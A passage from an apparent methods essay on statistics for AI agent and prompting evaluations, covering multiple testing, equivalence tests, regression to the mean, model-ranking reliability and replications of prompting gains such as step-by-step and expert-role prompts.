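| 1 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 4 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.090 |
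| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |

The data support the claim that at least three of the six models gain. Simply counting the *p*-values below 0.05 would give four.

The multiplier is 4 because, if only two of the six models truly gained, the other four did not, and at least one of the three smallest *p*-values must belong to one of those four. The chance that any of the four produces a *p*-value of 0.012 or less is at most 4 × 0.012, however the models are correlated. Three models also pass the Holm correction, so here the models that improved can be identified individually.

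Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets on which two methods were equally good. Counting significant results produced at least one false difference in 96% of the simulations, compared with 0.1% when using the multiplied *p*-values. A more powerful version, based on Fisher's method of combining *p*-values, was wrong in 2% of the simulations when the datasets were independent, but in 23% when many of them were correlated. It is therefore a poor choice for models tested on the same tasks. On real data, a method for classifying reviews was significantly better in 10 of 12 settings, but after correction the results supported an improvement in at least 6.

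The *p*-values have to be one-sided, so that only evidence of a gain counts. Another of their examples compares two methods for tagging parts of speech in 23 languages, and lists 11 significant differences and a corrected count of 6. The method under test was less accurate in seven of the 11 languages and in three of the six. If we halve the *p*-values for the languages where it was more accurate and count the others as no evidence, the results support only the claim that it is better in at least 3 of the 23. With two-sided *p*-values, models that a scaffold significantly hurt could likewise inflate the count of models it improves.

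For the 15 SkillsBench models in OpenHands, the rough standard errors support the claim that at least 12 improved. If the true standard errors were a quarter larger, the claim would be at least 10. Testing each model against a gain of 5 points instead of zero supports the claim that at least 9 of the 15 gained more than 5 points, which is more informative to a user than "15 of 15 improved".

### "No significant gain" is not "no gain"

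The models left out of such a count may still benefit from the scaffold. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's gain of 4.1 points in SkillsBench is compatible with no effect but also with a true gain of 9 points.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a scaffold makes no practical difference. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in use. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then checks whether the gain is above the negative margin and whether it is below the positive margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gain lies between those two limits.

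Yaron and colleagues used TOST to compare their fine-tuned small model, running with the scaffold, with GPT-4o running without it. On 500 questions, GPT-4o scored 0.8 points higher, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to +4.1. The test therefore showed equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. They justify the 5-point margin partly by the spread of scores on the leaderboard and the noise in their own measurements. Noise is a poor reason for a wide margin, because worse data would then make equivalence easier to claim. The margin also treats differences of less than 5 points as unimportant, yet their table of four models labels a gain of 2.6 points "effective".

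Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.3-point difference fails even the 5-point equivalence test. Its rough 90% interval on 100 questions extends about 10 points to either side, so the data don't show whether the scaffold is effective for this model. In the comparison with GPT-4o, the differences between paired answers had a standard deviation of about 45 points. With that much noise, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 690 questions, even if the true difference is exactly zero, and a 2-point margin requires about 4,300.

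The claim that a scaffold "helps most models and harms none" needs only the lower half of the test, which checks that no model loses more than the margin. Every model has to pass, so the largest *p*-value determines the result and needs no correction for multiple testing. With a 2-point margin, as in Gringras's safety study, the largest *p*-value among the 15 SkillsBench models is about 0.035, for Flash Lite. Based on the rough standard errors, the evidence supports the claim that no model loses more than 2 points with skills, although it can't show that all 15 gain.

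## Whether weaker or stronger models gain more

Skills may do little for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in SkillsBench, but they clearly help most of the others. People who build scaffolds often attribute such differences to the models' ability. Some claim that scaffolds help weak models most because they supply what those models lack, and others that strong models no longer need scaffolds. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, found several papers that report larger relative gains for weaker models. It treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the papers use different harnesses and define the gain differently.

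### The answer changes with the scale

SkillsBench can be used to test whether weaker or stronger models gain more. The correlation between baseline score and gain ranges from −1, when gain falls linearly as baseline score rises, to +1, when gain rises linearly with it.

| Scale of the gain | Correlation with baseline, all 18 rows | Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −0.03 | −0.33 |
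| Relative gain | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| Odds ratio (logarithm) | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| Normalized gain | +0.32 | +0.10 |

Weak models benefit most by relative gain, strong models benefit slightly more by normalized gain, and the gain in percentage points is unrelated to model strength. Most of the pattern in relative gains comes from dividing by the baseline. If every model gained 16.6 points, the relative gain would still be 104% for a model that starts at 16% and 32% for one that starts at 51.5%.

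The second column shows how much a single row matters. The 95% interval for the correlation in points runs from about −0.49 to +0.45, so the table is compatible with a moderate relation in either direction. A correlation can also miss a curved relation. The six configurations with the highest baselines gained 13.4 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the lowest six 17.2.

Strong models can still benefit from skills. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, which had the highest baseline, gained 15.8 points. Li and colleagues also tested whether strong models could write their own skills. In three configurations, the agent wrote a set of skills and then attempted the task with only those. Scores fell 8.1 to 11.5 points below the baseline, partly because the agents never opened some of the skills and partly because writing them took effort away from the task.

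Li and colleagues point out that MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) beat GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%). That comparison doesn't show which model gained more from skills. GLM 5.1 gained more, since its lead over MiniMax M2.7 grew from 14.6 points without skills to 23.5 with them.

The same problem affects comparisons between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published scores on software issues. GPT-4o scored 23.2% with its worst harness and 38.8% with its best, while Claude Opus, the stronger model, scored 73.2% and 77.6%. The gap is 15.6 points for GPT-4o and only 4.4 for Opus, but the best harness removed similar shares of the worst harness's failures, 20% for GPT-4o and 16% for Opus. The Opus figures also mix two versions of the model.

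### How noise in the baseline creates a false pattern

Regression to the mean can make weaker models appear to gain more from a scaffold that has no effect. If a model's baseline score is too low by chance and its score with the scaffold is typical, it looks like a weak model that improved. Likewise, a model whose baseline score is too high by chance looks like a strong one that got worse.

Let *B* be a model's true baseline and *G* its true gain, with *e* the error in the measured baseline and *f* the error in the score with the scaffold. Then

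measured baseline = *B* + *e*

measured gain = *G* + *f* − *e*

The error *e* appears in both lines with opposite signs. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values,

covariance(measured baseline, measured gain) = covariance(*B*, *G*) − variance(*e*)

The last term is always negative, so noise makes weak models appear to gain more than they do. If the true gain is the same for every model and all scores have the same standard error σ, the correlation between measured baseline and measured gain is −σ / √(2(σ<sub>B</sub>² + σ²)), where σ<sub>B</sub> is the standard deviation of the true baselines. The table uses a standard error of 5 points.

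| Standard deviation of true baselines (points) | Correlation produced by noise alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.32 |
| 20 | −0.17 |

The false negative correlation between baseline and gain is strongest when the models have similar ability. In SkillsBench, the baselines have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and each has a standard error of perhaps 2 to 3 points. If every model truly gained the same amount, noise alone would produce a correlation of −0.14 to −0.22. The observed correlation is −0.03, and correcting it for this noise gives +0.05 to +0.18, which is still close to zero.

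A similar error arises when researchers test a scaffold only on the tasks a model failed. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, a useless scaffold will appear to fix about half of those failures.

### Separating ability from gain

The simplest remedy is to measure ability separately from the gains. With three baseline runs per task, a researcher can use one run to rank the models and the other two to calculate the gains. Error in the ranking run then can't create a false correlation, because it doesn't enter the gains, though it can still weaken a real one. Splitting the runs removes only run-to-run luck, so for claims about new tasks, the researcher should rank the models on half of the tasks and measure the gains on the other half.

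Researchers can also rank models by a score from another source. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ranked ten Qwen and DeepSeek models by a published coding index, then ran each in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and a complex one, OpenCode. The complex harness helped weaker models more on repairing software issues, but mainly helped stronger ones on open-ended work with whole code repositories. Hu and colleagues suggest that only capable models can use the extra features reliably. However, the open-ended comparisons used only 70 and 54 tasks. If the two harnesses produce different results on a fifth of 54 pass/fail tasks, each model's gain has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the details of the second pattern are uncertain.

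When no separate measurement exists, the method that the medical statistician P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962 compares the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. For measured scores *b* and *s*,

covariance(*s* − *b*, (*s* + *b*)/2) = (variance(*s*) − variance(*b*)) / 2

If the scores with and without the scaffold are equally noisy, the noise cancels, so Oldham's method tests whether the scaffold spreads the models out or brings them closer together. In SkillsBench, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 9.8 points without skills to 11.5 with them, and Oldham's correlation is +0.28. The correlation drops to −0.02 if Flash Lite is excluded.

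Oldham's method is also biased if true gains differ between models for reasons unrelated to ability. Those differences add to the spread of the scores with the scaffold, which makes the correlation positive. A between-model standard deviation of 4.8 points in true gains would produce a correlation of about +0.18 in SkillsBench, well over half of the observed value.

Thompson, Smith and Sharp dealt with the same question for medical trials in 1997, where the issue was whether a treatment works better in patients at higher risk. Their models estimate each trial's true baseline and true effect together, allowing for error in both:

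true effect = average effect + β × (true baseline − average true baseline) + deviation

The slope β directly measures whether weaker or stronger models gain more, and the analysis usually uses log odds. In a scaffold study, each language model takes the place of a trial. The mixed-effects logistic model fitted to every run can also measure this if it allows a correlation between a language model's ability and the scaffold's effect on it. With 18 rows or fewer, any of these methods will give a wide interval.

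### Floors and ceilings

A model that already solves nearly every task has little room to gain. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office work with files and databases. In one task, the model had to count the orders above a threshold in a sales region. An easier version told the model to inspect the database's structure first and gave an important column a clearer name. Most configurations ran each version eight times on 30 random variants, and the average score rose from 19.56 out of 30 on the original to 29.25 on the easier version.

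| Configuration | Original task (of 30) | With hints (of 30) | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 5.9 | 30.0 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

Each configuration in these rows gained as much as the test allowed, so the size of its gain depends only on its baseline score. The rows therefore don't show that hints help more for weak models, or for models that don't reason before answering. On a harder task, the hints might have helped Maverick just as much.

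Weak models can have the opposite problem, as when Llama 3.1 8B failed the task even with the hints. If a scaffold reduces a model's mistakes on a task from five to three, the model still fails, and a pass/fail score shows no gain. Starace found both limits on the GAIA questions with attached documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved so few that its results reflect trouble with documents in general, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 solved all the level 2 ones with the simplest scaffold.

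Using tasks of medium difficulty reduces the problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The aim was to save money, and the filter cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the ranking of agents. It also leaves room for most models' scores to rise or fall. The pass rates should come from earlier agents, because choosing tasks with the same baseline runs used to calculate the gain would reintroduce regression to the mean.

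### Testing whether two gains differ

In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands gained 11.1 points from skills (*p* = 0.01 by the rough formula) and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 (*p* = 0.054). The two gains differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 6, so there is no evidence that skills affect the two models differently. A paper could still mistakenly report that skills help the older model but not the newer one, because only the older model's gain is significant.

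The correct way to compare two models' gains is an interaction test, which tests the difference between the gains. When both models ran the same tasks, the researcher subtracts one model's gain from the other's on each task and analyzes the results as paired differences. For many models, Cochran's *Q* or a likelihood-ratio test like Starace's serves the same purpose.

Comparing two models' gains takes more data than measuring one model's gain, because the difference between two independent gains has twice the variance of one. If each model's outcomes differ between conditions on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point difference between two models' gains takes about 1,260 tasks, twice as many as detecting a 5-point gain in one model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 tasks. Adding worked examples to the scaffold widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and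 Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, but the noise of a single trial is about two tasks by the paper's estimate. None of the three models tested showed a significant difference even between its best and worst scaffolds (*p* = 0.29 to 0.45).

The choice of scale can also produce an interaction, because a scaffold that doubles every model's odds of success adds different numbers of percentage points at different baselines. If a scaffold truly helps one model and hurts another, the two models respond differently on every scale, so such reversals are the best evidence that gains depend on the model.

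### Scaffolds that help some models and hurt others

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled source. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and includes tests of several benchmarks with more than one scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

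Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a "generalist" scaffold meant for many. The specialist scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. By a sign test, the second result is unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.006), but the first could be (*p* = 0.15). Both *p*-values are too small because the 12 comparisons aren't independent: they cover only nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings.

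Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard in 2026, when it covered 18 models. For each model that ran in two scaffolds, they drew an arrow from its cost and accuracy with the generalist to those with the specialist. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, the specialist has the model debug its own code in a loop, and it made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialist Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. The two patterns were about equally common across the leaderboard.

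All of these gains are relative to the generalist scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues stress. Many specialists would look far better against a baseline without tools. Some of the reversals on GAIA may also be noise, since most combinations of model, scaffold and task have only one run. With GAIA's 165 questions, a gain would have a standard error of around 4 points.

Roig's benchmark has a better-supported reversal, on a harder database task that asked for six facts instead of one. He added the same hints, plus a reminder that zero could be a correct answer. The average over all models rose from 5.84 to 7.33 out of 30. The best model in the benchmark, Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, got worse in all three of its test series:

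| Model and test series | Without hints (%) | With hints (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, compressed weights | 75.4 | 71.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, first full-precision series | 71.7 | 56.2 | −15.4 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, second full-precision series | 67.9 | 58.8 | −9.2 |
| Original Qwen3 235B | 45.8 | 55.0 | +9.2 |

Over the three test series, the best model's success rate fell from 71.7% to 62.2% with the scaffold, a drop almost four times its standard error. Regression to the mean can't explain the drop, because chance variation is too small with 720 runs per condition (240 in each series). An earlier release of the same model gained 9.2 points.

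Roig traced the loss to two changes in behaviour. With the hints, the model more often capitalised values such as "active", which the database stored in lower case. It also stopped looking up sample values to check its assumptions, but this can explain little of the drop, because it had looked them up in only 15 of 480 runs without the hints. The evidence is strong for this one question, but it can't show how often hints hurt strong models.

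*DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) isolated a much smaller part of a prompt. It measured the change in accuracy from adding a sentence expressing self-doubt to a prompt that already told the model to check its answer. The benchmark has 6,400 generated tasks in eight families, and six small models answered all of them in every condition.

| Model | Accuracy with a neutral prompt (%) | Effect of checking (points) | Effect of adding self-doubt to checking (95% interval) |
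|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.4 | +7.7 | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.7) |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 45.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 (+2.0 to +3.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 25.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 (−1.1 to +0.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | +1.5 | −0.9 (−1.3 to −0.5) |
| Tulu 3 DPO 8B | 16.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 (+1.1 to +1.9) |
| Tulu 3 SFT 8B | 13.5 | −0.1 | +1.0 (+0.6 to +1.5) |

The strongest model gained the most from the instruction to check and lost the most from the sentence expressing self-doubt. A paper that tested only one of these sentences could have concluded that strong models gain the most or that they lose the most, depending on which sentence it tested. Five of the six self-doubt effects remain significant after correction for multiple tests, so the reversal is real, though Llama's result is less certain because many of its answers hit the length limit.

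The effects vary even more within a model. For Qwen, the added self-doubt lowered performance by 8.1 points on tasks about switching rules and raised it by 2.1 on tasks about learning new ones. On the new-rule tasks, Llama lost 8.4 points and Tulu 3 SFT gained 8.9, although both come from the same Llama base model. The effect also depends on the instructions already in the task. For Phi, the self-doubt added 5.3 points when the task didn't ask for reasoning, and nothing when it asked for visible steps. Ahuja and colleagues tested only one wording of self-doubt, and rewording the tasks changed the sign of some small effects.

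### How the ranking of models changes

A scaffold can change the ranking of models only if some gain more than others. In SkillsBench, 25 of the 153 pairs of configurations change places when they get skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from sixth to twelfth, and GLM 5.1 rises from eleventh to fifth. Some of the swaps between nearly tied models are noise.

Gundlach and colleagues found that on GAIA, pairs of models kept the same order under both scaffolds only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random orderings. Rankings were mostly stable on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings under Claude Code and the specialist scaffold were negatively correlated.

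Noise lowers such agreement as well, so Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated it separately. For each benchmark, they calculated an inter-scaffold reliability, which is the expected correlation between the models' results under two different scaffolds. With many tasks, it approaches

σ<sub>M</sub>² / (σ<sub>M</sub>² + σ<sub>MA</sub>²)

where σ<sub>M</sub> measures how much models differ in general and σ<sub>MA</sub> how much the effect of a scaffold differs from model to model. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. If results follow a bell curve, two models keep their order about 55% of the time at the low end and 82% at the high end.

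The second term doesn't depend on the number of tasks, *n*, so a larger benchmark can't remove it. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing with more scaffolds would raise reliability more.

Ndzomga seems to disagree. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, he found that rankings remain predictable when scaffolds change, even though absolute scores do not. But he ranked complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, and asked whether a subset of tasks could reproduce the full ranking. Hardy and colleagues also found that fixed combinations of model and scaffold rank very reliably (0.94 to 0.99), while reliability for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore help people choose a product yet be a poor guide to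 which model will do best in a different scaffold.

### How many models an explanation needs

When researchers try to explain why some models gain more than others, for example by size, family or whether they reason before answering, each model is one data point, however many tasks it ran. Detecting a correlation between ability and gain with 80% power takes about 14 models if the true correlation is 0.7, 29 if it is 0.5 and 85 if it is 0.3. Related models provide less independent evidence, so the real numbers are higher.

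*Harness-Zero* (2026) reports a close correlation between model strength and gain from four models. In its scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. Compared with an automatically improved harness, this changed the success rate by +1, +4, −1 and −12 points, from the strongest model to the weakest. Only the weakest model's change was large, and its reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it looked at, mostly for the worse. This plausibly explains why one weak model did badly, but even four models in perfect order would give a *p*-value of only 0.08, and these four are not.

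Comparisons between two groups are also limited by the number of models. With three reasoning models and three chat models, even the most extreme result has a one-in-ten chance of occurring by luck, so a test that compares only the order of the gains can't find a significant difference. If gains vary as much as in SkillsBench, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 25 models in each group. Cho's distinction between chat and reasoning models in HEAT-24 is based on six models, and Starace's finding that model family matters more than ability is based on five, three from Anthropic and one from each of two other companies.

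The more explanations a researcher tries, the more likely it is that a false one will fit the data. Suppose a researcher has six models and considers five unrelated characteristics, each shared by three of them. The chance that at least one characteristic perfectly separates the larger gains from the smaller ones is about 41%, even if none affects the gain. An explanation found this way should be tested on models that weren't used to find it.

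A study may need fewer models if it compares pairs that differ in only one respect. HAL ran some models at two reasoning settings, and Roig ran several Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The two Tulu models in DoubtBench differ only in a final stage of training. That stage raised the effect of self-doubt by 1.4 points when the task didn't ask for reasoning and lowered the effect by 0.5 points when it did. One pair can't show that such training generally has this effect, but ten pairs that all changed in the same direction would be good evidence, even if the pairs differed from each other in other ways.

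## What happened when published prompting gains were tested again

Many well-known scaffolds are a single sentence added to a prompt. They are easy to test, so other researchers have retested several of them, usually on newer models. Most of the gains shrank or disappeared. This can happen because a gain was never real, because it existed only for older models, or because the new test was too weak to detect it. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show which explanation is right.

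### Five techniques, six models

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested five prompting techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The benchmarks were CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts), NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science) and a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Many of the questions were faulty, so they picked 150 sound ones by hand from each benchmark, 750 in all. They graded the answers with string-matching rules and GPT-4o, then checked the results by hand.

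The table compares the original claims, as Vaugrante and colleagues summarise them, with the average change they measured over all six models.

| Technique | Original claim | Change in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | 35.93% average improvement | 0 points (*p* = 0.80) |
| Telling the model to act as an expert | Better answers from GPT-4 48.5% of the time | +1 point (*p* = 0.21) |
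| Adding an emotional sentence | 115% relative improvement | +1 point (*p* = 0.74) |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | −1 point for both (*p* = 0.20 and 0.27) |
| Repeating the question | +2.7 points on GPT models, +2.5 on Llama 2 | Significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

The two figures for the emotional sentence, a gain of 1 point and a *p*-value of 0.74, are inconsistent. With 4,500 answers per condition, a 1-point gain should give a *p*-value near 0.2, as it does for the expert role, while a *p*-value of 0.74 corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 points. Either gain is tiny compared with the 115%, which came mostly from very low baselines.

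The published version of the study, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), added two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a sixth technique, in which the model rephrases the question before answering. It again found almost no significant differences.

### What the replication could detect

Vaugrante and colleagues expected the techniques to fail and treated non-significant results as support for this, but only an equivalence test can show that a gain is negligible.

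Their chi-square statistics match those from an unpaired test, although both conditions used the same questions. The table gives the smallest gain that an unpaired test would detect with 80% power if the models answered 80% of questions correctly. The last column assumes a paired test and a technique that changes the result on 10% of questions. Both columns treat the models' answers as independent.

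| Result tested | Answers per condition | Unpaired test (points) | Paired test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on one benchmark | 150 | 13 | 7 |
| One model on all benchmarks | 750 | 6 | 3 |
| All six models on all benchmarks | 4,500 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The pooled 95% interval for step-by-step prompting extends only about 1.6 points to either side of zero, which rules out an average gain close to the original one. The results for single models on single benchmarks are much weaker evidence. Llama 3 70B's score on StrategyQA fell by 11.3 points with step-by-step prompting (*p* = 0.03), but this was one of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and one or two of those should reach significance by chance alone.

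Repeating the question was the hardest technique to test because the original gain was so small. An unpaired test on 750 questions has only about a 26% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points in a given model. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points, or about 15 questions (*p* = 0.26). The rough interval for its gain, −1.3 to +5.3 points, includes both zero and the original gain. If repeating the question had changed whether the model answered correctly on only 5% of the questions, the gain would have been significant in a paired test (*p* = 0.02).

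For the two Llama 3 models, by contrast, the published statistics imply gains of roughly 7 to 11 points, several times the original average, if each test used the model's 750 answers. Vaugrante and colleagues concluded that the technique replicates only for Llama 3. The data support a gain for those two models, but they don't rule out a gain for the GPT models.

The benchmarks also limited some comparisons. Vaugrante and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on the cognitive reflection test, which left little room for gains, and recommend harder questions for newer models. Removing badly written questions made the test cleaner but may also have removed some that repetition or rephrasing would have helped with.

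Two of the replications measured something different from the original work. The expert-role study compared the overall quality of answers, including their helpfulness, while its replication measured accuracy. The study of user descriptions used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and isn't among the replication's five benchmarks. A null result on reasoning questions therefore leaves both original findings largely untested.

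### Misleading failures to replicate

Psychologists have argued about such differences for years. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, point out that replicators have their own incentive to report failures, since journals and colleagues give more attention to a famous finding that fails than to one that holds up. Replicators also make many choices about design and analysis, some of which make an effect harder to find.

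One study asked people shortly before an election about either "being a voter" or "voting". Official records showed higher turnout among those asked about "being a voter". A replication by Gerber and colleagues had more than 14 times as many participants and found no effect. But the original experiments took place just before a presidential election and a governor's election, while the replication used primaries, nearly half of which had only one candidate. Few people were likely to care about being seen as a voter in those primaries.

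Gerber and colleagues then ran a second replication during prominent elections and again reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed its data with a specification curve, which involves running every reasonable version of the analysis and reporting all the results. Of the 1,200 versions, 42% showed a significant gain in turnout, and the median gain across all versions was 2.9 points. To see how often this would happen by chance, they randomly shuffled the two wordings among participants 10,000 times and repeated all the analyses. Only 3.4% of the shuffled datasets produced as many significant results. The versions that used Gerber and colleagues' 95 control variables gave much lower estimates than the rest.

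This reanalysis also has weaknesses. Bryan led the original study, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they are not impartial. They used one-tailed tests. Their simplest analysis, of people surveyed the day before the election, gave *p* = 0.036, which a two-tailed test would double to 0.072. Their strongest result, a median gain of 4.2 points, covers only people surveyed one or two days before the election, a window they chose after analysing the data. The case is good evidence that a null result can depend on the replicators' choices, but it is less conclusive about whether the noun works.

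Bryan and colleagues warn that publishing the analysis plan in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the plan can include choices that hide an effect. A specification curve would suit prompting studies well, since extra versions are inexpensive to run. Researchers could vary the baseline wording, answer format, benchmark and grading rule, and report the gain for every combination.

### Models that already reason step by step

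The baseline wording matters most for step-by-step prompting. Vaugrante and colleagues told models in every condition to write the final answer after a marker, with no limit on the text before it. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the step-by-step instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy was practically the same. An answer of 531 characters leaves room for reasoning, so GPT-4o may already have been reasoning step by step without the instruction.

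In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) used a stricter baseline. They tested 14 models on 20 datasets, once with a prompt to answer immediately and once with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by as much as 41.6 on MATH, a harder set. It made little or no difference on questions of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

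Both studies can be right, because written reasoning greatly improves accuracy on mathematics, but a sentence asking for it adds little when a model reasons anyway. Vaugrante and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may have trained newer models to reason by default. They also point out that step-by-step prompting helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4o, though neither gain was significant. The original zero-shot study used older models such as GPT-3. Most likely, then, the gain from step-by-step prompting was real for older models, and newer ones get it without the prompt.

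Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning on MMLU, a general knowledge test, came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. A replication that uses mostly common-sense questions should therefore find a small average gain, even on a model that benefits a great deal from written reasoning. Of the five benchmarks Vaugrante and colleagues used, only NumGLUE is mainly about arithmetic. It had the largest gain, 2.8 points, but this was not significant (*p* = 0.18).

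### Effects that cancel across questions

Other failures come from treating an effect on some questions as an effect on all of them. In 2025, the Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School began a series of "Prompting Science" reports, based on far more runs per question than most studies use. In the first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, asking each question 100 times per condition. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

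Switching between the polite prompt and the command changed GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 points. The model did better with the polite prompt on some questions and with the command on others, and the differences balanced out over the full set.

With 100 runs per condition, the difference for one question has a standard error of at most about 7 points. If wording had no effect, the largest difference among GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would usually be about 20 points. Differences of 60 points between these two exact sentences are therefore too large to be chance. They don't show that politeness is the cause, because any small rewording might change the answers as much. Testing politeness would require several polite and several commanding versions rather than more runs of the same two sentences.

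Such effects make small benchmarks unreliable, even with many runs. If a wording's effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 20 questions would have a standard error of 4.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Over 198 questions, it would be 1.4 points. A researcher could therefore measure a real gain of 8 points on 20 questions and find no gain on another 20.

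Meincke and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's results depended on the scoring rule. It barely beat random guessing in most conditions when a question counted as solved only if all 100 answers were correct, but did much better when a majority was enough. Two teams with identical data could thus report different gains for the same prompt.

Later reports in the series tested other popular advice. A June 2025 report ran eight models 25 times per condition and found that step-by-step instructions could lower the accuracy of reasoning models. An August 2025 report found no significant overall effect from offering a model a tip or threatening it. Another test gave six models expert roles for questions in science, engineering and law. According to Penn Today, the university's news site, the roles produced no consistent gain in accuracy and sometimes made the results worse. This is consistent with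 the 1-point average gain Vaugrante and colleagues found on easier questions.

### Do prompting gains age?

If newer models need less prompting, the gains should shrink from one generation to the next. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. The tasks, taken from an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, ask for a Python function that works within an existing project. They discarded tasks where they couldn't extract code from at least one answer, which left 195, and ran each prompt three times.

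Rudyk and colleagues report relative gains, so the table gives percentage-point gains calculated from their counts of solved tasks. The older model's gain comes before the newer model's. Contrastive reasoning adds examples of correct and incorrect explanations to the step-by-step prompt.

| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples | +4.3, +1.2 | −2.1, +0.9 | +3.8, +4.8 |
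| Step by step | −0.5, −0.9 | −1.2, −0.5 | +3.4, −1.5 |
| Contrastive reasoning | +3.4, +3.9 | −1.9, +2.4 | +2.2, +5.0 |
| Step by step, in code | −3.1, −1.4 | +0.2, −0.7 | +2.7, −1.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the benefit of prompting techniques changes differently across generations of each model family, with GPT models needing them less and Qwen models still benefiting "substantially" from worked examples and contrastive reasoning. But the older Qwen model did worse with both techniques, and the newer one gained less than two tasks from worked examples. The published change of +7.9 for Qwen is the difference between two relative gains, −5.5% and +2.4%.

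The study includes no significance tests, and the changes are small compared with the likely noise. If a technique changes the result on 10% of the 195 tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the difference between two gains has one of about 3.2 (averaging over runs would lower both somewhat). The gain from worked examples fell by 3.1 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The largest of the 12 changes, about 5 points, was for step-by-step prompting in the Mistral family, but the newer Mistral model is also much larger than the older one (about 123 billion parameters versus 7 billion), which could also explain the change.

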